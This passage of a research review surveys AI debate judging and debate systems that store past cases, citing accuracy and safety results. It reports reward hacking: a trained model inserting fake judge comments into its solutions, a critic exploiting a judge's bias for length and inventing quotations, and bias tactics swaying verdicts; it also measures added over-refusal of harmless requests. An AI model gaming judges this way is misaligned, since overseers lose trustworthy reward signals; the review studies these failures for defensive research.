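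Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates. By default, it was right 69.8% of the time. Its accuracy was 78.5% when its prompt described a person with the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and the debaters could see that description. These are older models, so the gap between the formats is more informative than the absolute scores.

Judges may also favor an answer because of its source. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, told people that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and then had them check its answers. In their larger experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Afterwards, the freelancers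 were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

Half of the freelancers also received research questions written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who did the same research without AI help were also right 73% of the time.

That experiment involved a single adviser, not a debate. In an earlier one, Recchia and colleagues gave half of 192 participants arguments for both possible answers before they questioned an AI model. This made people more accurate when the model was wrong, though not overall. Participants who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. An opposing argument can thus weaken a judge's trust in a wrong answer even when the judge would do at least as well, on average, by copying the AI.

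Style can also change a verdict. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's arguments used professional jargon, extra length, flawed logic or a prominent early claim meant to anchor the reader. These techniques shifted verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The study used only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, although training debaters also selects for whatever sways the judge.

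### What the judges could remember

None of these studies tested a judge that had access to records of earlier debates. The table shows what each judge could retain from one case to the next.

| Study | Cases per judge | Records of earlier debates | Feedback on earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, people | 1 | None | None |
| Carro and colleagues, AI judges | About 200 | None | None reported |
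| Elasky and colleagues | 120 or 976 | None | None reported |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 8.8 debates on average | Own memory only | None reported |
| Recchia and colleagues | 4 or 48 | Own memory only | None reported |
| Liu and colleagues, detective stories | 1, after a practice case | None | On the practice case |

Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate to judge, so that it could not influence their judgment of another. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of a debate, but someone who decides a single case cannot repeat an error. Each AI judge decided many cases and so could repeat errors, but the published results give the AI judges' overall accuracy and do not show whether the same kind of mistake recurred.

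Recchia and colleagues came closest to a setting where people might learn, because their freelancers answered 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. A freelancer who misunderstood a rule of evidence could have repeated the mistake in every question that involved the rule. Without feedback, experience would have given that person no reason to change. If one freelancer worked out the correct rule, the other 105 had no way to consult it.

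### Training against a judge that never changes

Repeated errors become more serious when a judge's verdicts serve as training rewards. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model scores another model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If a trick gets the judge to accept a wrong answer, training makes the trick more common, and the judge keeps accepting it because it has no memory of earlier cases. Scores then rise while the quality of the answers falls, which is known as reward hacking.

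In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge whose weights never changed. The researchers used the problems' known answers only for measurement, not for training.

When the model trained alone, it learned to insert fake judge comments into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge gave higher scores even as the model's accuracy declined.

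In the debate version, the same model wrote a solution as Alice and criticized it as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favored Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. Bob therefore got a higher reward for exposing tricks that would otherwise fool the judge, and Bob was learning too. When the researchers used a critic that did not learn alongside Alice, the results were no better than training without a critic.

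| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to accuracy after the peak, which held steady with debate and fell without it. On a task with no known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer.

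Bob learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials without a length limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favored long text. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have cut out useful explanation. When they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning, Bob invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting Alice reply partly offset the damage.

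### Learning in the weights and learning in a record

In this system, learning from past debates changes the debaters but not the judge. If someone later showed the judge a solution with a forged approval and no critique, it would be no better protected than before training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, explain that they use only Alice's first answer after training, so users get no critique from Bob either.

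Alice and Bob learn from training which arguments win, not which verdicts were right. Suppose the refund shop trained two debaters before a judge that always counts the refund period from the purchase date, and no critique can change this. Training would reward the wrong reading and teach both debaters to use it. A record that the judge could read would provide different information, because it could include the supervisor's reversal, which comes from outside the debate.

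A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that stubborn judges are an obstacle. The researchers used the known answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the true verdict, but Bob improved only slowly. In a separate test, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite accurately, so the difficulty seems to have been in convincing the judge.

An advantage of learning in the weights is that it can extend to tricks nobody has described. But as with any retrained model, a supervisor can't remove a single bad lesson.

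Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that rules in the judge's prompt might reduce this kind of exploitation, which comes close to proposing a record for the judge. One such rule might be to ignore any approval that appears inside a solution. They leave the idea to future work, but they also hypothesize that strong training against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something in the process prevents this. A judge with a fixed list of rules is still a fixed source of reward, so the list would have to grow as the debaters found new tricks.

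## How AI systems store past debates and reuse them

Four recent systems, MeMAD, R2-MAD, RedDebate and Agora-Opt, store material from past debates and show it to models in new ones. The papers on all four report gains, but it is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the debates, because each system also stores information about which answers were right, or a substitute for it.

### Writing a record with the answer in hand

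*MeMAD* (Ling, Liao and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into two phases. In the first, three copies of GPT-4o-mini debate each training question for three rounds. After every round, the program checks each copy's answer against an answer key. The copies then write two kinds of reflection.

For a self-reflection, a copy receives a prompt containing the question, the correct solution, its own response and whether that response was right. It must write exactly three lessons, each with a sentence on how to apply it, without repeating the details of the problem. For a peer reflection, a copy that answered correctly writes three lessons for one that didn't, explaining where the other copy's reasoning went wrong.

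In one training question, Legolas flips a fair coin 2,008 times, Gimli flips another 2,009 times, and the task is to find the probability that Gimli gets more heads. The answer is exactly 0.5, but one copy calculated 0.5063. It stored the lesson to look for symmetry when comparing two similar random quantities.

A finished record contains the question, the correct answer, the copy's response and the reflections. Each copy keeps its own records and files successes separately from failures. A copy that got the kettle request wrong might store the lesson "check which event starts the clock".

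In the second phase, the copies debate new questions. The program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this list with those of the stored cases and adds equal numbers of the closest successes and failures to the prompt. The program searches before every round, including the first, so a copy can read old cases before it gives its first answer. In later rounds, the program adds the copy's latest answer to the query.

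### Which parts of the record help

| Test questions | Number | One model | Plain debate | MeMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 134 | 48.5% | 55.2% | 59.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 198 | 37.9% | 40.9% | 46.0% |
| Law | 276 | 39.5% | 42.5% | 45.7% |
| Economics | 211 | 68.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Average | | 48.6% | 52.2% | 57.2% |

The five-point gain over plain debate is about 41 more correct answers out of 819, 17 of them in economics. The comparison slightly favors MeMAD in two ways. The table uses whichever retrieval method worked best on each test set, and MeMAD's average with a single method throughout was 56.7%. MeMAD also ends a debate as soon as all three copies agree, which Ling and colleagues say shortens its output, so the two systems differed in more than memory.

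They then rebuilt the economics memory piece by piece, using a retrieval method that scored slightly lower on this subject. Plain debate answered 148 of the 211 questions correctly. With only old questions and their correct answers in memory, the score rose to 159. Adding the copies' own responses and self-reflections raised it to 162, and adding peer reflections raised it to 164. Stored questions and answers alone accounted for 5.3 of the 7.6 percentage points gained. The material from the debates accounted for the other 2.3 points, or five questions, which is too few to rule out chance.

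Records picked at random from the economics memory raised accuracy from 70.1% to 73.9%, half of the full gain. Because these records weren't chosen for relevance, some of the benefit probably came from having solved questions in the same subject and format.

One result does favor the reflections. Ling and colleagues took the memory from the mathematics problems, kept only the reflections, and used them on a multiple-choice mathematics test. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 76.5%, so the reflections could help without the old questions and answers. However, the copies had seen the correct solutions when they wrote the reflections.

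For the refund shop, these results suggest storing the dates and the supervisor's ruling first, and adding the panel's arguments to the prompt only if they prove useful.

### Choosing cases by how far the panel agrees

Jin and colleagues built R2-MAD to address shared misconceptions. It changes both a member's own leaning and the influence of the other members, using records that describe the state of a debate as well as its subject. Each record covers one round and contains the question, the member's previous answer, a two-sentence summary of the discussion, the share of members who agreed, everyone's answers and the correct answer. A set of 633 economics questions yields about 1,270 records for each member.

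When a new debate is under way, the program first measures consensus, C, as the share of members who favor the most popular answer. It then sets a number λ:

λ = 1 − 0.9 × C

In a panel of three, λ is 0.7 if all members disagree, 0.4 if two agree and 0.1 if all agree. The program makes a shortlist of records that resemble the present debate, and picks from it one at a time, each time taking the record with the highest score:

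score = λ × (similarity to the present debate) × r − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to a record already picked)

Here r is 1 if the member ended the old debate with the right answer and 0 otherwise. The first term favors relevant successes, and the second penalizes repetition. As agreement grows, λ falls and variety counts for more. This is meant to expose a confident majority to cases that went differently.

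For example, suppose the program has already picked one kettle case. A second kettle case ended correctly and has a similarity of 0.7 to the present debate and 0.9 to the first pick. A lamp case ended wrongly and has a similarity of 0.3 to the first pick. With λ at 0.7, the second kettle case scores 0.22 and the lamp case −0.09, so the program picks the second kettle case. With λ at 0.4, it picks the lamp case, which scores −0.18 against −0.26 for the second kettle case.

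The formula can select failed debates but does not prioritize them. Since r is 0 for a failed debate, the first term is 0 however relevant the case is, and relevance only affects whether the case makes the shortlist. A record of a majority misreading the same clause therefore gets no extra points for being the warning the panel needs.

R2-MAD is also limited by when it retrieves memories. Members give their first answers without any, and the debate ends when everyone agrees. If all three members of the refund panel started with the misreading, the debate would end before R2-MAD retrieved anything, so it could help only when they were split. MeMAD could help in both situations because it shows members old cases before their first answer. On a yes-or-no question, the consensus rule also gives the same λ, 0.4, in every debate that continues, because exactly two of the three members agree.

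### Weighting members by their past reliability

The retrieved records have a second use in R2-MAD. For each member, the program compares the present answer with the answers that member gave in the retrieved cases and computes a confidence score:

c = sum of (similarity × correct) ÷ sum of similarities

where "correct" is 1 or 0 for each old answer. Suppose that a member argues for refusing the kettle refund, and that the similarities to this member's answers in three old cases are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. If the member was wrong in the first two and right in the third, the score is 0.5 ÷ 2.0, or 0.25. A score below 0.45 adds a "low confidence" label to the answer when the others read it, and a score above 0.55 adds a "high confidence" label.

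In the theory behind the method, a low weight shrinks the factor by which an answer changes a reader's odds. In the earlier example, two refusals and one payment pushed a model's odds to 28 to 3 in favor of the misreading. If each refusal gets a weight of one half, its factor falls from 4 to its square root, 2, and the odds become 7 × 2 × 2 to 3 × 4, or 7 to 3, which was the model's own leaning. If the retrieved rulings are also five times as likely under the correct reading, the odds become 7 to 15, and the correct reading has a 68% probability.

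Jin and colleagues prove that the two adjustments reinforce each other in this way if the retrieved cases favor the truth and the low weights fall on the members who are wrong. If the search returned ordinary refund requests, those members would look reliable, because they usually decide such requests correctly. The real system also can't edit a model's probabilities, so it can only add the labels and rely on the model to take them into account.

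### What R2-MAD gained

The researchers tested debates with three members and three rounds on hard mathematics, economics, engineering and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. For three of the models, they also tested a vote among nine separate answers from one model, the same number of answers as in a full debate.

| Model | Vote among nine answers | Plain debate | R2-MAD |
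|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 64.8% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | – | 70.2% | 71.7% |

R2-MAD had the best average for every model, but it beat plain debate by 0.9 to 3.6 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat the vote by only 1.4 points. R2-MAD also took about 1.5 to 2 times as long as plain debate.

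The gains were larger on questions that most members had first answered wrong, which the method was meant to help with, though most of these panels still ended up wrong. R2-MAD with Qwen2.5-7B corrected 29% of these questions in economics, compared with 18% for plain debate. In engineering, it corrected 27% (42 of 155), compared with 17% (27 of 155). With Qwen3-8B, it led on three of the four test sets, but in economics every method stayed below 10%.

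Jin and colleagues selected these questions based on the first answers in the plain-debate runs. If the R2-MAD runs generated new first answers, some questions would have started with fewer wrong members in those runs, which would exaggerate R2-MAD's advantage. A comparison of R2-MAD with and without the confidence labels is therefore useful. On engineering questions, members of the Qwen2.5-7B panels who held the right answer gave it up in 41% of opportunities without labels and 26% with them. The labels reduced such losses in nine of the twelve combinations of three models and four test sets.

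The next comparison separates the two uses of memory. In the "labels only" column, the program still uses the records to score each member but doesn't show the old cases to the panel.

| Model | Plain debate | Old cases only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.4% | 49.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.1% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 76.8% | 78.2% | 78.0% |

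For the two weaker models, neither use helped much alone, but the two together did better. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three, gained nothing measurable from reading old cases. It scored 78.2% without them and 78.0% with them, and using the cases without labels did no better than plain debate. It may have gained a little from knowing who had been reliable.

The elaborate retrieval rule had a small effect. On economics and TruthfulQA with two models, it averaged 66.3%, compared with 65.7% for the best version with a fixed λ and 64.7% for a search by similarity alone. Random cases gave 63.5%, barely above the 63.0% average for plain debate on the same tests. In MeMAD, by contrast, random cases gave half of the benefit.

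### The same memory for a single model

If old questions and answers do most of the work, a single model should benefit from them too, without any debate. Jin and colleagues checked this in an appendix, giving one model the same number of cases from the same memory. Averaged over the same four combinations of model and test, the results were:

| | Without old cases | With old cases |
|---|---|---|
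| One model | 59.9% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 63.0% | 66.3% |

The single model gained 2.1 points and the panel 3.3, so the panel seems to have made somewhat better use of the records. But the single model's results were inconsistent. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 67.5% to 72.3%, matching the full R2-MAD, while Gemma fell slightly. The panel also had up to nine answers to draw on, compared with one for the single model. A vote among nine answers from a model that had read the old cases would be a fairer comparison, and would cost the refund shop less to run.

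Comparing the two papers gives another reason for caution. Both tested GPT-4o-mini on the same 134 hard mathematics problems. MeMAD raised accuracy from 55.2% to 59.0%, whereas R2-MAD left accuracy at 56.0%. In economics, where the test questions differed, MeMAD gained 8.1 points and R2-MAD gained 0.7. The papers used different prompts and stored cases, and Jin and colleagues did not compare R2-MAD with MeMAD, so these results don't prove that the simpler system is better. Still, R2-MAD's more sophisticated retrieval did not bring larger gains for this model, perhaps because retrieval happens only after the members have answered.

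### Hiding doubtful answers within one debate

In MAD-M2 (multi-agent debate with memory masking), which Tian and colleagues proposed in 2026, "memory" means the transcript of the current debate, and the system carries nothing over to the next case. Between rounds, it selects which previous answers to hide so that a mistake doesn't spread to the next round.

The system has two ways of deciding. In the subjective version, the members judge each answer themselves. In the objective version, the program keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, meaning the text most predictable to the model. Neither version receives feedback on whether the answer was right.

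In Jin and colleagues' tests, objective masking scored lower on average than plain debate with all three small models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.1% with masking and 57.1% without, and Qwen3-8B scored 73.2% and 77.1%. The losses were largest on TruthfulQA, where Qwen3-8B dropped from 84.3% to 70.5%. A popular misconception may well be more predictable text than the truth, which would explain that drop, but the researchers did not test this. Subjective masking did better on engineering questions, where Qwen3-8B scored 70.0%, compared with 63.4% in plain debate and 63.8% with R2-MAD.

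These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may not have found the best settings for MAD-M2. The figures are consistent with Tian and colleagues' conclusion that neither version of masking is better everywhere. Both versions would have the same weakness on the refund clause, because a panel that finds "34 days, out of time" convincing is likely to hide the answer of the one member who counted 26.

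### Lessons from unsafe answers

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) used stored lessons to prevent a different kind of repeated error, unsafe responses. Three models discuss a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. In the version that worked best, a fourth model questions their reasoning. After three rounds, LlamaGuard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, labels every response. If any response is unsafe, another model reads the debate and writes a lesson for later debates.

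The experiment compares several forms of memory. One adds written lessons to the prompt when a similar request arrives. Another uses the lessons for further training, which updates the weights after every ten new lessons. A third has a model turn each lesson into a rule that blocks matching requests before any debater sees them. The table gives the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

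| Method | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no debate | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Debate without memory | 21.0% | 28.9% |
| Debate with written lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% |
| Debate with lessons in the weights | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| Debate with both | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| Debate with blocking rules | 3.6% | 0.2% |

These reductions are far larger than the gains from MeMAD and R2-MAD, but the task is also easier. A refusal is an acceptable answer to almost every request in HarmBench, so one habit can prevent thousands of different errors, whereas no single habit answers economics questions. Fixed rules written by people also worked well here. Single models that criticized their own answers against such rules gave unsafe responses 15.4% and 8.3% of the time, close to the figures for written lessons. On CoSafe, which hides its harmful requests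 in ordinary conversation, learned lessons did clearly better, with 3.1% and 3.4% unsafe responses compared with 8.1% and 11.2% for fixed rules.

The most informative test of the memory used datasets of requests that were not used to build it. Qwen3-8B, answering alone, gave unsafe responses to 41.5% of the requests in WildJailbreak. With written lessons from HarmBench debates in its prompt, the share fell to 6.5%, and with lessons from CoSafe to 7.0%. The lessons carried over to new requests, but two quite different sources worked almost equally well, which suggests that the lessons made the model more cautious in general more than they helped it handle particular cases.

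More cautious models may also refuse harmless requests. Asad and colleagues tested for this with safe questions that look dangerous. Written lessons hardly changed how often Mistral, Llama and Phi answered them. Putting lessons in both the prompt and the weights lowered the rate of full answers from 73.6% to 59.6% for Mistral and from 80.8% to 72.8% for Phi. Asad and colleagues did not report this check for Qwen3-8B, the model in the WildJailbreak test.

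Another experiment tested collecting lessons from shorter debates, which ended once all three responses were safe. Stopping early would have cut the number of responses by nearly half, but a memory built from the shorter debates left 17.8% of responses unsafe, compared with 16.0% for one built from full debates. The shorter debates missed the mistakes of some models that gave safe responses at first and unsafe ones later. MeMAD and R2-MAD also run their training debates for the full three rounds. A refund panel that stopped at the first agreement would save money on each case but learn less from it.

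### Records of how a disagreement ended

Agora-Opt is the only one of the four systems with a separate store of how disagreements ended. Lin, Ling and colleagues designed it to turn descriptions of planning problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, into mathematics (*From Soliloquy to Agora*, 2026). Two teams built on different models, usually GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each write a set of equations and a program, which a standard solver runs to produce a number. If the numbers differ or a program fails, the teams read each other's work and revise their own for up to three rounds. If they still disagree, the system takes the answer that changed less in the last round.

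The system's memory has three stores. One holds programs that ran successfully, another holds code errors and their repairs, and the third holds debates that began in disagreement and ended in agreement. The system files each debate under the problem and a summary of the conflict, and keeps the main arguments and the solution the teams settled on. A new debate can draw on the two closest matches.

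To measure what each part contributes, the researchers removed them one after another.

| Parts removed so far | Complex textbook problems | Industrial problems | Selected hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate memory | 80.2% | 72.0% | 67.0% |
| Also the memory of repairs | 76.6% | 64.0% | 59.0% |
| Also the memory of working programs | 64.9% | 61.0% | 56.0% |
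| Also the debate itself | 62.2% | 59.0% | 21.0% |

Removing the debate memory lowered scores by 0.9, 2 and 3 points on the three problem sets, which is one, two and three problems, since each set has about 100. Removing the other two stores lowered scores by a combined 11 to 15 points. The parts were removed in a fixed order, so each drop depends on which parts remained, and the debate memory may have had little left to add. The result still resembles MeMAD's economics test, where worked solutions also helped much more than the record of the argument.

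One of the problems shows how a precedent can mislead. The task was to buy two brands of paint as cheaply as possible while meeting chemical requirements. Both teams received the same three old cases. One was about blending paint and allowed fractions of a unit, while the other two were about producing art and required whole units. DeepSeek-V3 followed the paint case and found a cost of $68.06, which required buying part of a can. GPT-4o followed the art cases and found the correct $78.00.

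In the first round of debate, each team adopted the other's position. They needed two more rounds to settle on whole cans. The misleading precedent had the most similar subject.

### When agreement stands in for the answer

Agora-Opt needs no answer key because a debate qualifies for storage when both programs run and their results agree. Lin and colleagues call such results solver-verified, but the solver verifies only the calculation. If both teams had settled on allowing fractional cans, the solver would have returned $68.06 for both teams, and Agora-Opt would have stored the mistake as a resolved disagreement.

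On the hard problems, both teams started with wrong answers in 34 of 100 cases. Debate corrected eight of these, which is impressive because a judge choosing between two wrong answers could not have corrected any. In the 30 cases where one team started with the right answer, debate reached it 26 times. In total, 30 final answers were wrong, and any that followed a disagreement and ended in agreement would qualify for storage.

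The four systems thus depend on outcome signals of very different quality.

| System | What marks a past answer as right |
|---|---|
| MeMAD and R2-MAD | The answer key of a test set |
| RedDebate | A safety classifier |
| Agora-Opt | A program that runs and two teams that agree |

LlamaGuard agreed with human labels on 87% of 315 responses, which is good enough to be useful, but it also scored the final results in RedDebate. If it tends to miss some kind of harm, the system never stores a lesson about that harm, and the final score doesn't show the omission. Part of the measured improvement could also come from producing responses that LlamaGuard labels safe, whether or not they are, which is the same risk that a fixed judge creates in training.

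Jin and colleagues suggest that a verifying model or the result of running a program could replace the answer key in R2-MAD, but they used only the key in their experiments. They warn that a memory of mistaken debates could strengthen a wrong consensus, and they advise auditing the memory before any serious use.

The member who argued for refusal scored 0.25 when the supervisor's rulings decided which old answers were correct. If the shop had no supervisor and treated each majority verdict as correct, and the majority had made the same mistake in the first two cases, both old errors would count as successes. The same formula would then raise the member's score to at least (0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 2.0, or 0.75. The label would change from "low confidence" to "high confidence", which would push the panel towards the misreading.

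### Gains for stronger models

Most of the evidence comes from small or old models. The strongest model that any of these four systems combined with a memory of past debates was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, which one version of Agora-Opt paired with DeepSeek-V3. The pairing raised the average score over eight test sets only from 84.6% to 85.4%. Asad and colleagues tested Grok-4, the full DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together, but without stored lessons. Over three rounds of debate, unsafe responses fell from 5.5% to 0.5%, from 28.3% to 2.5% and from 9.0% to 1.3%.

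Where researchers compared stronger and weaker models, the stronger ones usually gained less. When Ling and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the records that GPT-4o-mini had built up, the two models improved on plain debate by 1.9 and 2.8 points in economics, compared with 8.1 for GPT-4o-mini itself. On the science questions, they improved by 1.6 and 0.5 points, compared with 5.1. The gains may be smaller partly because the borrowed records described another model's mistakes. Jin and colleagues explain a similar pattern in their own results more simply, saying that stronger models already know much of what the memory contains.

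That explanation applies to economics and science, which models learn about in training, but much less to a shop's own reading of its returns clause or a bank's internal procedures. In the banking experiment, corrected lessons greatly helped Claude Sonnet 5, a far newer model than any of these. The model worked alone, so the experiment didn't test debate. But it suggests that the small gains on general-knowledge tests are a poor guide to how much records could help a panel whose cases depend on local rules, provided someone tells the panel when it was wrong.

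## What a record of dissent adds

Agora-Opt stores a debate only if the two teams end up agreeing, so its memory contains no unresolved dissents. How much a panel loses by discarding these dissents depends on how often they are right.

### How often the minority is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) put 1,754 questions from six test sets to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three models answered alone, debated for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

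The majority was right on 74.3% of all the questions and wrong on about 450. On 175 of those 450, or 39%, one member had the correct answer, so a file of dissents would contain it. The file would also contain 511 dissents from verdicts that He and colleagues count as correct, and the votes alone don't show which group a dissent belongs to.

Minority Sentinel is a small program, made of decision trees, that is designed to separate them. The researchers trained it on split votes whose correct answers they knew. For each new split, it uses 22 measurements from the debate log, eight of them supplied by GPT-4o, to estimate the probability that the minority is right. It overturns the majority only if that probability exceeds a conservative threshold.

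| Rule for split votes | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The program recovered only 22.3% of the correct dissents, but it seldom overturned a correct verdict. GPT-4o recovered more of them but still did more harm than good. A later panel that reads old dissents runs the same risk, because a persuasive but mistaken dissent could lead it to abandon a sound ruling. The gain of 1.7 points is somewhat optimistic because He et al. chose a separate threshold for each test set using that set's answers. The best single threshold gave a gain of 1.1 points.

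The program relied most on how often other members endorsed each side's reasoning. It did best in mathematics, where a dissenter can point to a specific mistake, and recovered 11 of 16 correct dissents there without wrongly reversing a verdict. On a test of what pronouns refer to, it recovered one of 21. A record of only the vote count, such as "two to one", would lose the information that made these recoveries possible.

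Sorting dissents by kind of case makes them more informative. If the refund panel's members vote independently, about 288 of the 1,000 requests produce a split, and the dissenter is right in only 48 of them, or one in six. But on the misread clause, the panel splits on about 32 of the 50 requests, and the dissenter is right in 22. A supervisor who found the same point about the same clause in 22 dissents would have good reason to check it, even if no customer had appealed.

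### Members who keep their dissent to themselves

A system can record only the dissents that members state. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, built a mathematical model of a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each member has a private answer and a public one, and four numbers describe what happens in a round of discussion:

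- c, the withholding rate, is the probability that a member who privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a, the internalization rate, is the probability that a member who does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- ρ sets how readily a member who states its own answer reconsiders it. The probability is ρ times the share of visible answers that differ from its own.
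- r is the probability that reconsidering leads to the right answer.

The last two combine into the net correction rate, which is the rate of moves towards the right answer minus the rate of moves away from it:

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

Suppose that nearly everyone starts out wrong. In each round, open dissent adds to the correct minority at a rate of (1 − c) × γ, and silent conformity takes away from it at a rate of c × a. The minority grows if the first number is larger, which happens when c is below a critical value:

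c* = γ / (γ + a)

With ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the net correction rate is 0.6 and the critical withholding rate is 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.55. If members withhold 30% of their dissents, the gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the correct minority grows. If they withhold 70%, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the minority disappears.

The formula assumes a large group in which each member sees at least three others, so it fits a panel of three only loosely, but it still helps show when candor is not enough. A model that reconsiders the refund clause will probably misread it again. If r is 0.3, then γ is −0.4 and the critical rate is zero, so the panel stays wrong even if every member speaks freely. The dissent could then help only someone outside the discussion, such as the supervisor, or a later panel that also had the supervisor's ruling.

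To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues put four or five copies of the same AI model in a group and gave each copy different evidence about a task. In one task, the group was a hiring panel choosing between two candidates. After each round, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask each member privately for its answer. Across nine AI models, discussion helped less the further the withholding rate rose above its estimated critical value. This pattern held in three of the four sets of tasks and was unclear in the fourth.

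Members withheld less when their instructions included the sentence "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement," and more when told that the team valued cohesion. The researchers also controlled withholding directly by replacing the members' public answers. When they made everyone state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they published everyone's private answers, only GPT-4o-mini improved. The other three models in that test already gave the same answer in public and in private, so they had little hidden dissent to reveal.

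A group can lose evidence as well as votes. Models that reasoned step by step mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. Groups recovered from a wrong majority more often than the formula predicts, and they did so when members shared evidence that the others lacked. This is a reason to record the evidence behind a dissent along with the dissenting answer.

### Recording views before the discussion

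A panel can avoid some of this loss by saving each member's first answer before anyone sees another's. After discussion there may be no dissent left to record, since copies of one model often end up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer.

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studied what happens to a model's correct first answer under pressure. The model completed a statement, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted colleagues then all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with a note that it had been submitted.

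| Model | Gave in with its first answer visible | Gave in with its first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

Seeing its own answer made a model more resistant in three cases and less resistant in the fourth. But the test included only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so holding firm was always right. On the refund clause, most first answers are wrong, and displaying them during the discussion could make the misreading harder to correct. Saving them for the record without displaying them during the discussion avoids that risk.

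Ni and Zou also looked for the question's unstated middle step ("Spain" in the example), using a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words the model is close to producing. When the first answer was hidden, all four models still represented this step after giving in, more strongly than an unrelated alternative. A model can state the majority's answer while still computing part of the reasoning against it, so a final vote of three to nil may overstate how much the members agree.

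However, a committee member can represent a step internally without believing it. Ni and Zou also used the internal readings to infer how each member would vote in unscripted debates. After the first round of discussion, these inferred votes were no more accurate than the votes members stated. A written first answer is easier to collect than internal readings, and a supervisor can read it.

### What to write down about a disagreement

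A record has limited room, so someone has to decide which parts of a disagreement to keep. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 decisions, such as a hospital's choice of a scanner supplier. Of the 12 facts given for each decision, five supported the right choice, three supported a rival and four were irrelevant. Four members stated these facts in a scripted discussion, a program condensed the discussion into a short note, and a separate model made the decision from the note.

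One rule for protecting minority views kept the facts that the fewest members had mentioned. On average, it did no better than picking facts at random (64.0% against 64.5% for Qwen2.5-7B). Its success depended on who held the useful facts. When they came from single members and the misleading ones came from everybody, the rule led to the right decision 90% to 97% of the time, but when this was reversed, it did so only 18% to 40% of the time.

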